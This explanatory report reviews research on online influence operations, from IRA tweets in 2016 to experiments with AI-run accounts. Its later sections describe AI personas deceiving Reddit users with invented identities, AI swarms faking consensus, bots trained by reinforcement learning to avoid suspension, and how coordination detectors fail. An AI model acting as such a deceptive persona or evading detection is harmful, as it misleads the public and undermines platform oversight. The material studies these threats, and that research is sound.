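The researchers then tested whether people with more IRA tweets in their feeds changed their minds more between April and the election. They compared each respondent's later answers with the same person's earlier ones to reduce distortion from lasting differences between people, such as education or party loyalty. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political ideology, positions on eight issues or how far apart people thought the candidates were.

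### What an equivalence test can rule out

A study may be too small to detect a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there was no effect. Eady and colleagues therefore used equivalence testing, which measures how large an effect the data can rule out.

The researcher first chooses a margin, for example 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, and then tests separately whether the data are compatible with an effect of +0.2 or more and with an effect of −0.2 or less. If both possibilities can be rejected at the 5 percent level, the researcher concludes that the true effect is between −0.2 and +0.2. This is the same as checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval fits inside the margin.

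For 17 of the 18 outcomes on issues, ideology and polarisation, the tests ruled out a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes large changes of opinion, but 0.2 is 20 times the effect of the issue advertisements in the field experiment, so the tests would have missed an effect of the tweets about as large as that of ordinary political advertising.

The researchers used their model to simulate how respondents would have voted if none had received any IRA tweets. The estimated effect of the tweets on the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

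Eady and colleagues compare the estimated gain for Trump with his winning margin in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 points. They write that the estimated gain was below 0.7 points in 95 percent of simulations, but the upper end of their interval is 0.78, just above the Wisconsin margin.

However, neither 0.7 nor 0.78 is directly comparable with that margin. The researchers scored each respondent +1 for moving from preferring Hillary Clinton in April to voting for Trump, −1 for the opposite change and 0 for no change. A result of 0.78 points therefore means a net 0.78 percent of respondents switched from Clinton to Trump. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would change by twice that, or 1.56 points.

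But all the respondents used Twitter, and only about 21 percent of American adults did. If the tweets affected no one else, and Twitter users were as likely to vote as other people, a change of 1.56 points among Twitter users would be about 0.33 points across the whole electorate. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan, which was 0.23 points, but less than half his margin in Wisconsin. If no other state had changed hands, Clinton would have needed both states and Pennsylvania to win.

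This rough calculation suggests that IRA tweets probably did not decide the election by persuading the people who saw them. It assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin were similar to the national sample and that the study's comparison was fair.

There are several reasons to doubt the second assumption:

- Someone who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to him later. Many of the people who received the most IRA tweets were in this position, which could have hidden an effect in Trump's favour. Eady and colleagues got similar results from a model that took people's original preference into account, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.
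- The IRA had been posting in English well before April 2016. Any change of opinion it had caused by then would already be part of people's answers to the first survey.
- With 15 people receiving 70 percent of the exposures, the study has very little information about what heavy exposure does.

Researchers could not have run a randomized experiment on this question. As Tucker told Hendrix, they would have had to assign people at random to follow Russian trolls before anyone knew who the trolls were, and doing so would have been unethical anyway. The study remains the best direct evidence on whether IRA tweets affected votes in 2016.

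### Betting odds on Russian holidays

Almond and colleagues tried to avoid the problem that people who see troll posts may already differ from those who don't. They had found that the IRA accounts posted 35 percent less in English on Russian holidays. These holidays have no obvious connection with American politics, so they work a little like an experiment that reduces trolling on certain days. If trolling helped Trump, his prospects might look slightly worse on those days.

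The study measured Republicans' chances of winning using prices from two betting markets, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets. If a contract that pays a dollar when a Republican wins trades at 52 cents, the implied chance of a win is 52 percent. The study compared prices on 15 Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016 with prices on the ten days before and after each one.

On Russian holidays, the Republicans' implied chance of winning on PredictIt was about 0.9 percentage points lower, and the Democrats' was higher by about the same amount. US holidays had no such effect. Because trolling fell by about a third on Russian holidays, Almond and colleagues estimate that stopping it completely would have moved the odds by around three points. They describe the pattern as "consistent with successful Russian interference in support of Trump".

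The drop in trolling is well established, but its connection with the odds is much less certain. With only fifteen days, an unrelated seven-point change on one of them would add almost half a point to the average. Several of the holidays fell on eventful days in American politics. In 2016, Russia Day coincided with the Orlando nightclub shooting, and International Women's Day coincided with the Michigan primary. The researchers' statistical tests allow for the small number of holidays, but they can't separate the effect of a holiday from the effect of news on the same date. Agreement between the two markets doesn't solve this, because bettors in both were reacting to the same news.

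How the effect would work is also unclear. If trolls had persuaded some voters to support Trump, those voters would presumably still support him after a day with fewer tweets. A change in the odds on the holiday itself fits better with bettors judging the race partly by what they see on Twitter that day. In that case, the trolls would have influenced the odds without necessarily changing any votes.

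Almond and colleagues found no detectable effect on the odds for the 2020 election, although they had only eight holidays to study, all years before the vote. They don't attribute the whole change in the 2016 odds to IRA tweets, because the same employees may also have posted less on Facebook and Instagram on holidays.

### Polls that followed the retweets

In *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), Damian Ruck and colleagues compared weekly polls with the number of retweets that IRA accounts received. An increase of 25,000 retweets predicted a rise of about one percentage point in Trump's polling a week later. The polls did not predict later retweets, so the retweets were apparently not just a reaction to good polls.

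But political events could have affected both the retweets and the polls. Almond and colleagues quote research showing that the trolls reacted to such events, including Clinton's stumble at a ceremony on 11 September 2016 and the announcement that she had pneumonia. Trolls can post within minutes of an event and collect retweets the same day, while pollsters need several days to question people and publish the results. The polls would therefore change after the retweets even if no voter had ever seen a troll's tweet.

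The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. A one-point shift in national polls would mean that more than a million voters changed their answers, or about 50 for every additional retweet. Retweets can reach many people, but the survey by Eady and colleagues found that most IRA tweets went to a small and heavily Republican group.

### Jamieson and the hacked emails

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best-known argument that Russia probably did affect the result. In *Cyberwar* (2018), she considers the trolls together with the Russian hackers who stole and leaked emails from Democrats. Her argument relies on earlier research into how news coverage influences which issues voters think about. If the leaks changed the news in the last weeks of a close campaign, they could have affected millions of people who had never seen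 a Russian account.

The timing of the leaks gives this argument some support. WikiLeaks published emails from the Democratic National Committee in July 2016. On 7 October it began releasing emails from John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, soon after a recording emerged in which Trump boasted about groping women. Hendrix also mentions Jamieson's discussion of James Comey, the FBI director, who allegedly relied on a Russian forgery when deciding how to speak publicly about the investigation into Clinton's email server.

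Jamieson's case and the survey results are compatible because they mostly concern different things. Eady and colleagues measured the relationship between tweets and the people who could have seen them. They say their study does not cover hacking, Facebook or other forms of interference.

It is also more plausible that the hacked emails had a large effect than that the tweets did. News organisations and candidates discussed the emails for weeks before an audience that included undecided voters. But nearly everyone who followed the campaign encountered that coverage, so researchers can't compare them with similar people who didn't. Researchers also don't know what journalists would have covered instead, which might have been the recording of Trump or another story about Clinton.

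A change of less than one percentage point could have altered the election result, so any number of small influences could have been decisive. Tucker mentions the weather in Wisconsin as an example. The closeness of the election therefore doesn't settle whether the Russian operation changed the result. The operation as a whole might plausibly have made the difference, but the available evidence is too weak to say that it probably did. If it did, the hacked material is a more likely explanation than the fake accounts.

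### Effects that surveys of ordinary users miss

All these studies measure average changes among voters or in the odds, but a fake account can also have an effect by reaching one influential person. TEN_GOP, an IRA account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, had more than 150,000 followers. Donald Trump Jr., the campaign adviser Kellyanne Conway and other members of Trump's circle cited or retweeted it. Eady and colleagues' data include such retweets whenever a respondent followed the person who made them.

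Their data don't cover tweets seen outside Twitter. Special counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference found that American news organisations had quoted IRA tweets as the opinions of real Americans. Someone who saw a tweet only in one of those articles, or in a screenshot on Facebook, would count as unexposed. If the tweets influenced such people, the study would understate the effect of exposure, because its comparison group would have seen some of the same content.

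Tucker accepts that a single tweet could in principle have led to a major news story, but says researchers would then have to compare that story with all the other news people saw during the campaign. This seems right, and it applies to most anecdotes about successful trolls. When a newspaper quotes a troll account, the operation has fooled a journalist, but its effect on readers could still be negligible.

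Trolls can also influence what people do without changing their opinions. In May 2016 the IRA's activity led to a protest in Houston where demonstrators and counter-demonstrators confronted each other. A survey about immigration or candidates would not detect this influence, since the people who turned up probably had strong views already.

Surveys also miss harassment, such as the attacks on the Chinese diaspora that Linvill attributes to Spamouflage. If a campaign of abuse drove ten dissidents off a platform, they and their readers would lose something important, but a survey of 1,500 Americans would probably include none of them. To measure this kind of harm, researchers would need to follow the targets and compare how much they posted before and after the attacks.

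An operation may cause distrust because people believe that it worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's campaign "may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Years of discussion about whether Russia had changed the 2016 result may have made American elections seem easy to manipulate. Tucker thinks this could have made some people more willing to believe Trump's false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 election, though he doubts that Russia planned it this way.

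He also calls the idea speculation. Eady and colleagues last contacted their respondents after the 2016 election, so their data can't test it. Trust in elections has fallen mainly among Republicans, who had less reason than Democrats to think that Russia had stolen the 2016 election and who heard claims of fraud directly from Trump. Researchers could test part of the idea by randomly giving people either an accurate or an exaggerated account of a foreign operation, then asking how much they trust the vote count.

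If the idea is correct, exaggerating an operation's success could help the operation achieve its aims. But a finding of little or no effect can also mislead people. The journalist Glenn Greenwald cited the study by Eady and colleagues to support his view that concern about Russian interference was a conspiracy theory. Tucker replied that the study took Russian interference as its premise, and that a foreign government's attempt to influence an election threatens national security even if it fails.

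## Experiments and simulations with AI-run accounts

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) needed hundreds of employees to pose as Americans and other internet users, and few of these employees had advanced English. A language model can do much of that work at very little cost. It can make the same point in a hundred different ways, so an operator no longer has to post identical text from many accounts. An account can stay in character for months if software saves its biography and past posts and gives them to the model each time it writes a post. The model can also reply to what someone has just written, which older bots did badly.

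Researchers have tried to find out how much this matters by running AI accounts themselves. This lets them know exactly which accounts are fake, which is rarely possible in studies of real platforms. But most of these experiments also use an artificial platform, and some use an artificial audience.

### The argument about AI swarms

The best-known warning is an article in *Science* by 22 researchers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

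- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal or sensible partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's combined judgement is most useful when its members reach their views independently. A swarm could place seemingly unrelated personas in many communities, all arriving at the same opinion in their own words. It could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. The researchers also expect swarms to be useful for harassment, because a journalist who received abuse from a thousand personas might mistake it for real public anger.

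They present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Their argument is least convincing where they use the IRA's 2016 campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions, to illustrate the limits of human labour. Most of the IRA's tweets went to a small group of strong Republicans. The IRA would still have needed an audience among undecided voters, which more accounts and better English don't guarantee.

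No one has yet documented a swarm of this kind in wide use. In October 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, reported "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of AI use:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or rewords messages | Run the campaign |
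| Coordinated personas | Maintains distinct identities across accounts | Direct most of the activity |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to engagement | Supervise less closely |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Need not direct the campaign continuously |

Most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described seem to belong to the first two levels. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider the fourth level speculative and expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, since people can supply local knowledge, established accounts and personal credibility. They add that models work less well in many African languages, which makes fake personas in those languages easier to recognise but also makes detection software less effective.

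### Persuasion in conversation

Several large experiments have tested whether a conversation with AI can change political opinions. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model that was trying to persuade them, and the researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was about 40 percent more persuasive than a short message written by the same model. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

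The researchers also tested what made a model persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the participant's personal details made little difference. The most successful instructions led the model to include many factual claims in its replies. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

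In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked before the 2024 election with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, around four times the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier tests. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

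These are good randomised experiments and show that current models can change some people's political opinions. They don't show what an AI-run account would achieve in a social media feed. The participants had agreed to take part, were paid and spent several minutes on a single subject. Someone scrolling through a feed may give a post one second, and can ignore any reply. Suppose a full conversation moves people by 10 points, but only one in 1,000 people who see an account's posts has such a conversation. If the posts have no effect on anyone else, the average change among everyone who sees them is 0.01 points.

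A social media feed could also make AI more persuasive in some ways. Participants in these experiments knew they were talking to a machine, whereas an AI account can pose as a neighbour or a fellow sufferer. The experiments also tested one persuader at a time, so they provide no direct evidence about the false consensus that worries Schroeder and colleagues.

### The Zurich test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to real conditions by running AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview forum without telling its users. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments between November 2024 and March 2025.

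Some comments used only the text of the original post. For others, a second language model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier activity. According to the researchers' draft, the personalised comments earned deltas 18 percent of the time and the generic ones 17 percent, compared with about 3 percent for comments by ordinary users. The researchers also wrote in the draft that no user had suggested that AI might have written the comments. Reddit later said that its systems had detected many of the accounts.

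The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They objected mainly that nobody had consented to being a subject. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, and the accounts had invented sensitive personal histories. One posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Inferring users' ethnicity and politics from their posts raised a separate privacy concern. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

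The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. They argued that society needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

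The gap between 18 and 3 percent probably exaggerates AI's advantage. The ordinary comments included quick remarks by people making little effort to persuade, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. People who post on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments, so they are unusually willing to consider them. A delta records only what someone said in public that day, so it does not show whether their opinion changed for good. The similar results for personalised and generic comments are more informative. Like the British experiment, they suggest that personal data adds little to a well-argued reply.

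### BotSim and its missing replies

Experiments on unwitting users are hard to justify, so researchers usually test detectors on bots they build themselves and keep off real platforms. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) combined the records of 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The real users had posted in six news forums between June 2023 and June 2024. The bots mixed disinformation about Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics with ordinary discussion of the news, and had posting statistics modelled on those of real users.

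Qiao and colleagues trained and tested 11 detectors on this dataset, BotSim-24, and on older ones. Here are the accuracies of four of them, in percent:

| Detector | Information used | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Account metadata | 85.0 | 75.7 |
| Wei and Nguyen's network | Text | 71.3 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa with a neural network | Text and metadata | 85.1 | 67.6 |
| BotRGCN | Text, metadata and connections | 86.8 | 89.9 |

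Labeling every account in BotSim-24 human would be right about 66 percent of the time, so the two detectors in the middle rows had learned almost nothing useful. Both had been trained on BotSim-24 accounts, so unfamiliarity with AI-written posts can't explain their poor results.

BotRGCN did well partly because of a flaw in the simulation. The researchers had collected the human posts before they created the bots, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot. A graph detector can use the lack of human replies to separate the two groups. When Qiao and colleagues reversed the direction of some connections to imitate human replies, the graph detectors performed worse. Their performance recovered when many more connections were reversed, presumably because that created a new artificial pattern. BotSim is therefore good evidence that older text and metadata detectors can fail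 against AI-run accounts, but not that graph detectors will succeed.

A stricter test is to train detectors on one collection and test them on another. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes training detectors on the Twitter accounts in TwiBot-22 and testing them on four sets of simulated AI bots, including BotSim's. A detector could still fail this test because Reddit users behave differently from Twitter users, rather than because AI runs the bots.

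### A simulated Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested methods that look for coordination instead of scoring accounts individually. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. A Telegram channel broadcasts to subscribers, and other channels can forward its messages.

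In the first part of the study, the researchers added fake channels to the real data without posting anything on Telegram. Each simulated campaign had 5, 10 or 20 of these channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, in the style of a real one, along with posts that promoted an invented story. The researchers then checked whether five kinds of detector ranked the campaign channels above the real ones.

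Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns that did the specific thing the detector looked for. Identical-text matching, for example, had an AUC of 1 when the channels copied one another but was no better than chance (0.36 to 0.53) when each wrote its own version.

A semantic detector did much better. It turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a Russian post and its English translation get similar lists. It then looks for posts from different channels that are very similar in meaning and appear within six hours of each other. Its AUC was 1.00 for every campaign in which each channel posted about the invented story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

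Campaigns that posted about the story only once a day were much harder to find. The detector measures the link between two channels by dividing the number of matching posts by the channels' typical output, and a channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. If each campaign post matched one post in every other campaign channel and ordinary posts never matched, a channel with ten ordinary posts and four campaign posts a day would score 5 × 4/14, or 1.43. With one campaign post a day, it would score 5 × 1/11, or 0.45. In the first week of July, about one in ten of the real channels the researchers measured scored above 0.44.

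For one of these quieter campaigns, the AUC was still 0.94, but only about one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. An AUC of 0.94 means that a campaign channel outranks 94 percent of the 195 real channels on average, which leaves about a dozen real channels ranked above it.

In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6 percent of the real ones, or roughly 30 real channels for every 8 from the campaign. The detector wrongly flagged 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran and 29 percent of those that collect open-source intelligence, but 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Channels that relay the same news agencies look coordinated, and the detection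 method determines which political groups are wrongly flagged as a result.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation in which a language model ran 100 channels based on real ones, while 20 official and state-media channels replayed their real messages. They did not tell the model that a war would start on 13 June. The simulated channels still followed the real rise and fall in daily coverage fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two simple statistical models. But their coverage of the conflict only doubled on the first day of the war, while the real channels' coverage rose more than tenfold.

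When the researchers put the campaigns into this simulation, every detector failed. The semantic detector's AUC fell to about 0.6, and catching 80 percent of the campaign channels meant flagging more than half of the others. The main reason was that the simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style. Their median similarity score was 6.1, about 40 times that of the real channels, so the whole simulated network looked like one large campaign.

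This result provides little evidence about detection on Telegram today, but it is a serious problem for anyone who tests detectors only in simulations. *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng, 2025) also reported that networks of AI-generated accounts differed from real bots and real people in both language and connections. If people increasingly use AI to write their own posts, though, real platforms may become more like the simulation.

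In the runs where some simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 channels repeated a campaign story in their own words. The semantic detector then wrongly flagged many of them as part of the campaign. It could make the same mistake with real people who believe a campaign's claims.

### People and software against adaptive bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which the bots, unlike those in the earlier experiments, learned from being caught. Their controller used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. It gained points when its bots attracted followers or changed the sentiment of other accounts, and lost points when an automatic detector suspended a bot. The controller was first trained on simulated users.

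The experiment took place on DartPost, a private platform built for research, because the major platforms ban such bots. Over five days, 80 bots promoted four positions, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The researchers recruited 225 people, and 86 of them took an active part. Each day, participants could report accounts they suspected of being bots, but they never learned whether they were right.

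Participants did not get better at this over the five days. They reported only about a quarter of the accounts, and 38 of the 80 bots received no reports. Several reports together were a fairly good sign that an account was a bot. Bots made up 47 percent of the accounts with one report and 86 percent of those with four, although only seven accounts had exactly four.

La Gatta and colleagues combined the reports, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate, and achieved 67 percent precision and 51 percent recall. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers calculated each person's accuracy from the same experiment. Detectors trained on older Twitter datasets had lower precision, and two of them flagged nearly every account. People and software tended to catch different bots, so combining the two approaches might help.

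The researchers then retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment. A weighted combination of detectors had 83 percent precision and 67.5 percent recall. Adding the human reports raised precision to 87 percent and left recall unchanged, so the reports reduced false accusations but did not help find more bots. La Gatta and colleagues recommend that platforms use either this combination, which was the most accurate, or one called Meta Voting, for its F1 score of 0.80. However, the precision and recall they report for Meta Voting give an F1 score of about 0.74.

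All these precision figures would be much lower on a real platform, because about half of the test accounts were bots. If only 1 percent were bots and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in ten accounts flagged by the most accurate combination would be bots.

### Coordination without a human organiser

The DartPost bots had a central controller for each campaign. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, asked whether AI agents would coordinate without one. They simulated a small social network of 50 agents, ten of which had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. The researchers ran each of three versions three times:

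| Measure | Operators knew only the goal | Operators also knew their teammates | Operators also agreed on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of the posts they reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

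On several measures, operators given only a list of their teammates coordinated almost as much as those who regularly discussed strategy. Even without the list, operators overwhelmingly reposted one another. If they had chosen accounts at random, about 18 percent of their reposts would have gone to other operators.

The coordination left traces that existing methods look for. The ordinary agents' reposts were much less similar than the operators', with a similarity of only 0.11, and their posts were also much less alike in meaning. This is mildly encouraging for detection, but the operators' task was to spread a hashtag and did not include avoiding notice.

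The experiment provides much weaker evidence about influence. More than 80 percent of the ordinary agents who shared the campaign's politics used its hashtag after seeing it in ten posts or fewer. But these agents were also language models, and real users ignore most of the hashtags they see. When the operators were better organised, their posts did not get more comments from ordinary agents, and their audience did not become more varied.

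Larger simulations have the same limitation. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. The researchers ran each simulation with and without the campaign's operators and measured the difference in the simulated public's beliefs. When an agent encounters a post, a language model assesses it, and a formula chosen in advance determines how far the agent's belief moves. The researchers can therefore trace every change to particular posts and compare platform designs. But the size of the change depends on their formula, and they say it does not estimate how many real people a campaign would persuade.

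## Mistaken flags and the choice of remedy

When a detector or an investigator wrongly flags someone as a troll or bot, that person may lose their account, their audience, or their reputation for sincerity. The harm depends on how the platform and the public respond to the flag, and on whether the person learns of it in time to object.

### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, opened a website called Hamilton 68. The site summarised posts from more than 600 Twitter accounts that the group described at launch as linked "to Russian influence activities online". Journalists relied on it for stories about Russian bots promoting American causes, including through hashtags about the 2018 Parkland school shooting. The group never published the list of accounts, so journalists couldn't check whose posts they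 were describing.

Twitter reconstructed the list from the website's requests for data. Twitter's staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi quoted in Twitter Files' *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR* (2023). Only 36 of the 644 accounts had registered in Russia, the Daily Dot reports. One of the others belonged to a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution. Yoel Roth, a senior Twitter employee, complained that real people had been called Russian stooges "without evidence or recourse".

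The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had never called every account Russian or a bot. An algorithm had picked the most influential accounts in networks that engaged with Russian propaganda, "wittingly or unwittingly", and nobody had reviewed every account because the site was meant to show the behaviour of the whole group. The Alliance had published reminders that some accounts belonged to real users and had disputed some news stories that misused its data. It said it kept the names secret to protect people from harassment, and that nobody had lost an account because of the list.

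Much of this is fair. A researcher can study who spreads Russian propaganda without accusing each person of working for Russia. The country of registration is also weak evidence, since the Internet Research Agency (IRA) hid its location. But if a list mixes Russian state media with Americans who share some of their views, a popular hashtag on that list may just reflect American news. The Alliance points out that accounts Twitter later linked to foreign operations had mentioned #releasethememo, a Republican campaign, more than 5,000 times. This shows that foreign accounts used the hashtag, but not that the dashboard could detect them. The Alliance's own analysis at the time put their share of the activity at "a very, very small percentage".

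In Racket News' *Hamilton 68*, Taibbi mocks the idea that choosing accounts by algorithm excuses the failure to check them individually. The emails show a poor method and careless publicity but no intent to deceive, so they don't support his stronger charge that the project was a fraud. Twitter also bears some responsibility. Roth proposed an ultimatum, "you release the list or we do", but the company only raised its doubts with reporters off the record. People began to find out they were on the list in January 2023, four years after the site closed.

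### A real protest on a fake Page

On 31 July 2018 Facebook disabled the event "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", a protest against a white nationalist rally planned for the following month in Washington. A Page named "Resisters", which Facebook had just removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, had created the event. Administrators of five genuine Pages had then joined as hosts and posted practical information such as transport and meeting places. About 2,600 users were interested and more than 600 had said they would attend, according to Facebook (2018).

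The evidence against Resisters was fairly good. A known IRA account had been one of the Page's administrators for seven minutes, and another had shared one of its events. Facebook still declined to attribute the Page to any group or country. Shut It Down DC, a coalition of local protesters, accepted that Resisters had created the event but said it "was used for legitimate protest organizing and promotion", as DCist (2018) reports. The local organisers had supplied their own messages, graphics and videos. Andrew Batcher, an organiser, told reporters that real people had taken over the event page, according to the Manila Bulletin (2018).

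Facebook said it acted when it did because the protest was approaching, and that it was sharing what it knew while the investigation continued. It contacted the five Pages' administrators and began notifying users the same day. But the EFF (2018), a digital rights group, objected that the organisers had no chance to explain their role before the event disappeared. HuffPost reports that several activists thought Facebook's email was spam or an attempt to steal their passwords. Facebook offered to help promote a replacement page, which soon listed more than 1,500 people as attending or interested.

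A more accurate detector would not have prevented this mistake, because Facebook was apparently right about Resisters. It went too far by also removing the genuine hosts' work. It could have removed Resisters, left the event with the other five Pages and disclosed who had created it. Facebook had done something similar in Egypt in 2010, after it removed the page "We Are All Khaled Said" because its administrator used a false name. After campaign groups appealed, Facebook allowed the page to operate under a new administrator.

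Leaving the Washington event up would have been somewhat risky, since the IRA had used events to set opposing protesters against each other. Facebook would have needed to make sure that the new hosts controlled the arrangements, rather than anyone from Resisters.

### Data centres and the "Chinese psyop"

Some investors and officials were blaming China for American opposition to data centres well before X reported a suspected Chinese bot farm in August 2026. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data-centre project in Utah, said his team had examined internet addresses and found two Chinese "cells" in the state. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy, along with some of their current and former employees.

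Both organisations denied it. O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), the reporters checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade. *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that O'Leary called China's role "an irrefutable fact" but offered no concrete evidence.

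X's announcement gave believers in this theory a real Chinese operation to cite. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) based its headline on the takedown, although the article calls the opposition "very real" and cites a survey in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Jim Prosser, a former Twitter communications chief, told Axios that talk of a "Chinese psyop" was "worrying and frustrating". When an interviewer on Fox News asked Texas governor Greg Abbott whether China was driving the concerns, Abbott said that he had restricted data centres after listening to constituents, though he thought China was trying to influence the debate.

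In X's defence, it had called the debate "legitimate" and had not said the accounts' claims were false, but it published no figures for their reach. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, searched stored data for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash* reports that he identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts". His search covered one hashtag, so other posts from the 200 accounts may have drawn more engagement.

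People can make this kind of accusation without a detector, because they treat the critic's opinion as the evidence. Suppose 20,000 genuine X users had criticised data centres and all 200 suspected accounts were still active. Someone who called every critic a Chinese bot would be wrong about 99 percent of them. Elon Musk, who owns X, and OpenAI, which reported the same campaign in June, also depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, recommends taking such companies' reports "with a pinch of salt".

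### Anonymous speakers, organisers and targets

A false name protects people who would face punishment for speaking under their own. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) mentions journalists and activists who have fled their countries and whose governments may still pursue them. Others use pseudonyms to hide their politics from an employer or their illness from relatives. A rule that treated every invented identity as deceptive would silence many of these people along with the trolls.

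A union, a church or a protest coalition may ask its members to post the same message at the same time, because one person's complaint is easier to ignore than many. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, warn that false positives and opaque enforcement can silence activism. When a platform removes one group, others may stop coordinating for fear of the same treatment.

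But leaving fake accounts alone can silence people too. If hundreds of spam replies bury a dissident's post, readers may miss it even though nobody has deleted it. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes spambots that targeted political discussions among Chinese-language users of X, many of whom had come to X to escape censorship at home. The bots active in May 2024 were all created in April, and their operators had probably let them age so that X would be less likely to catch them.

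An exiled dissident may need both a pseudonym and protection from other people's fake accounts. A platform could take away the pseudonym if it removes every suspicious account, but it could leave the dissident exposed to spambots if it removes none.

### A different threshold for each remedy

A platform can reduce this conflict by choosing a remedy that suits its level of certainty. Let p be the probability that an account is fake, B the harm that a remedy prevents if it is, and C the harm that the remedy does if the account is genuine. Acting is worthwhile on average when

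p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C).

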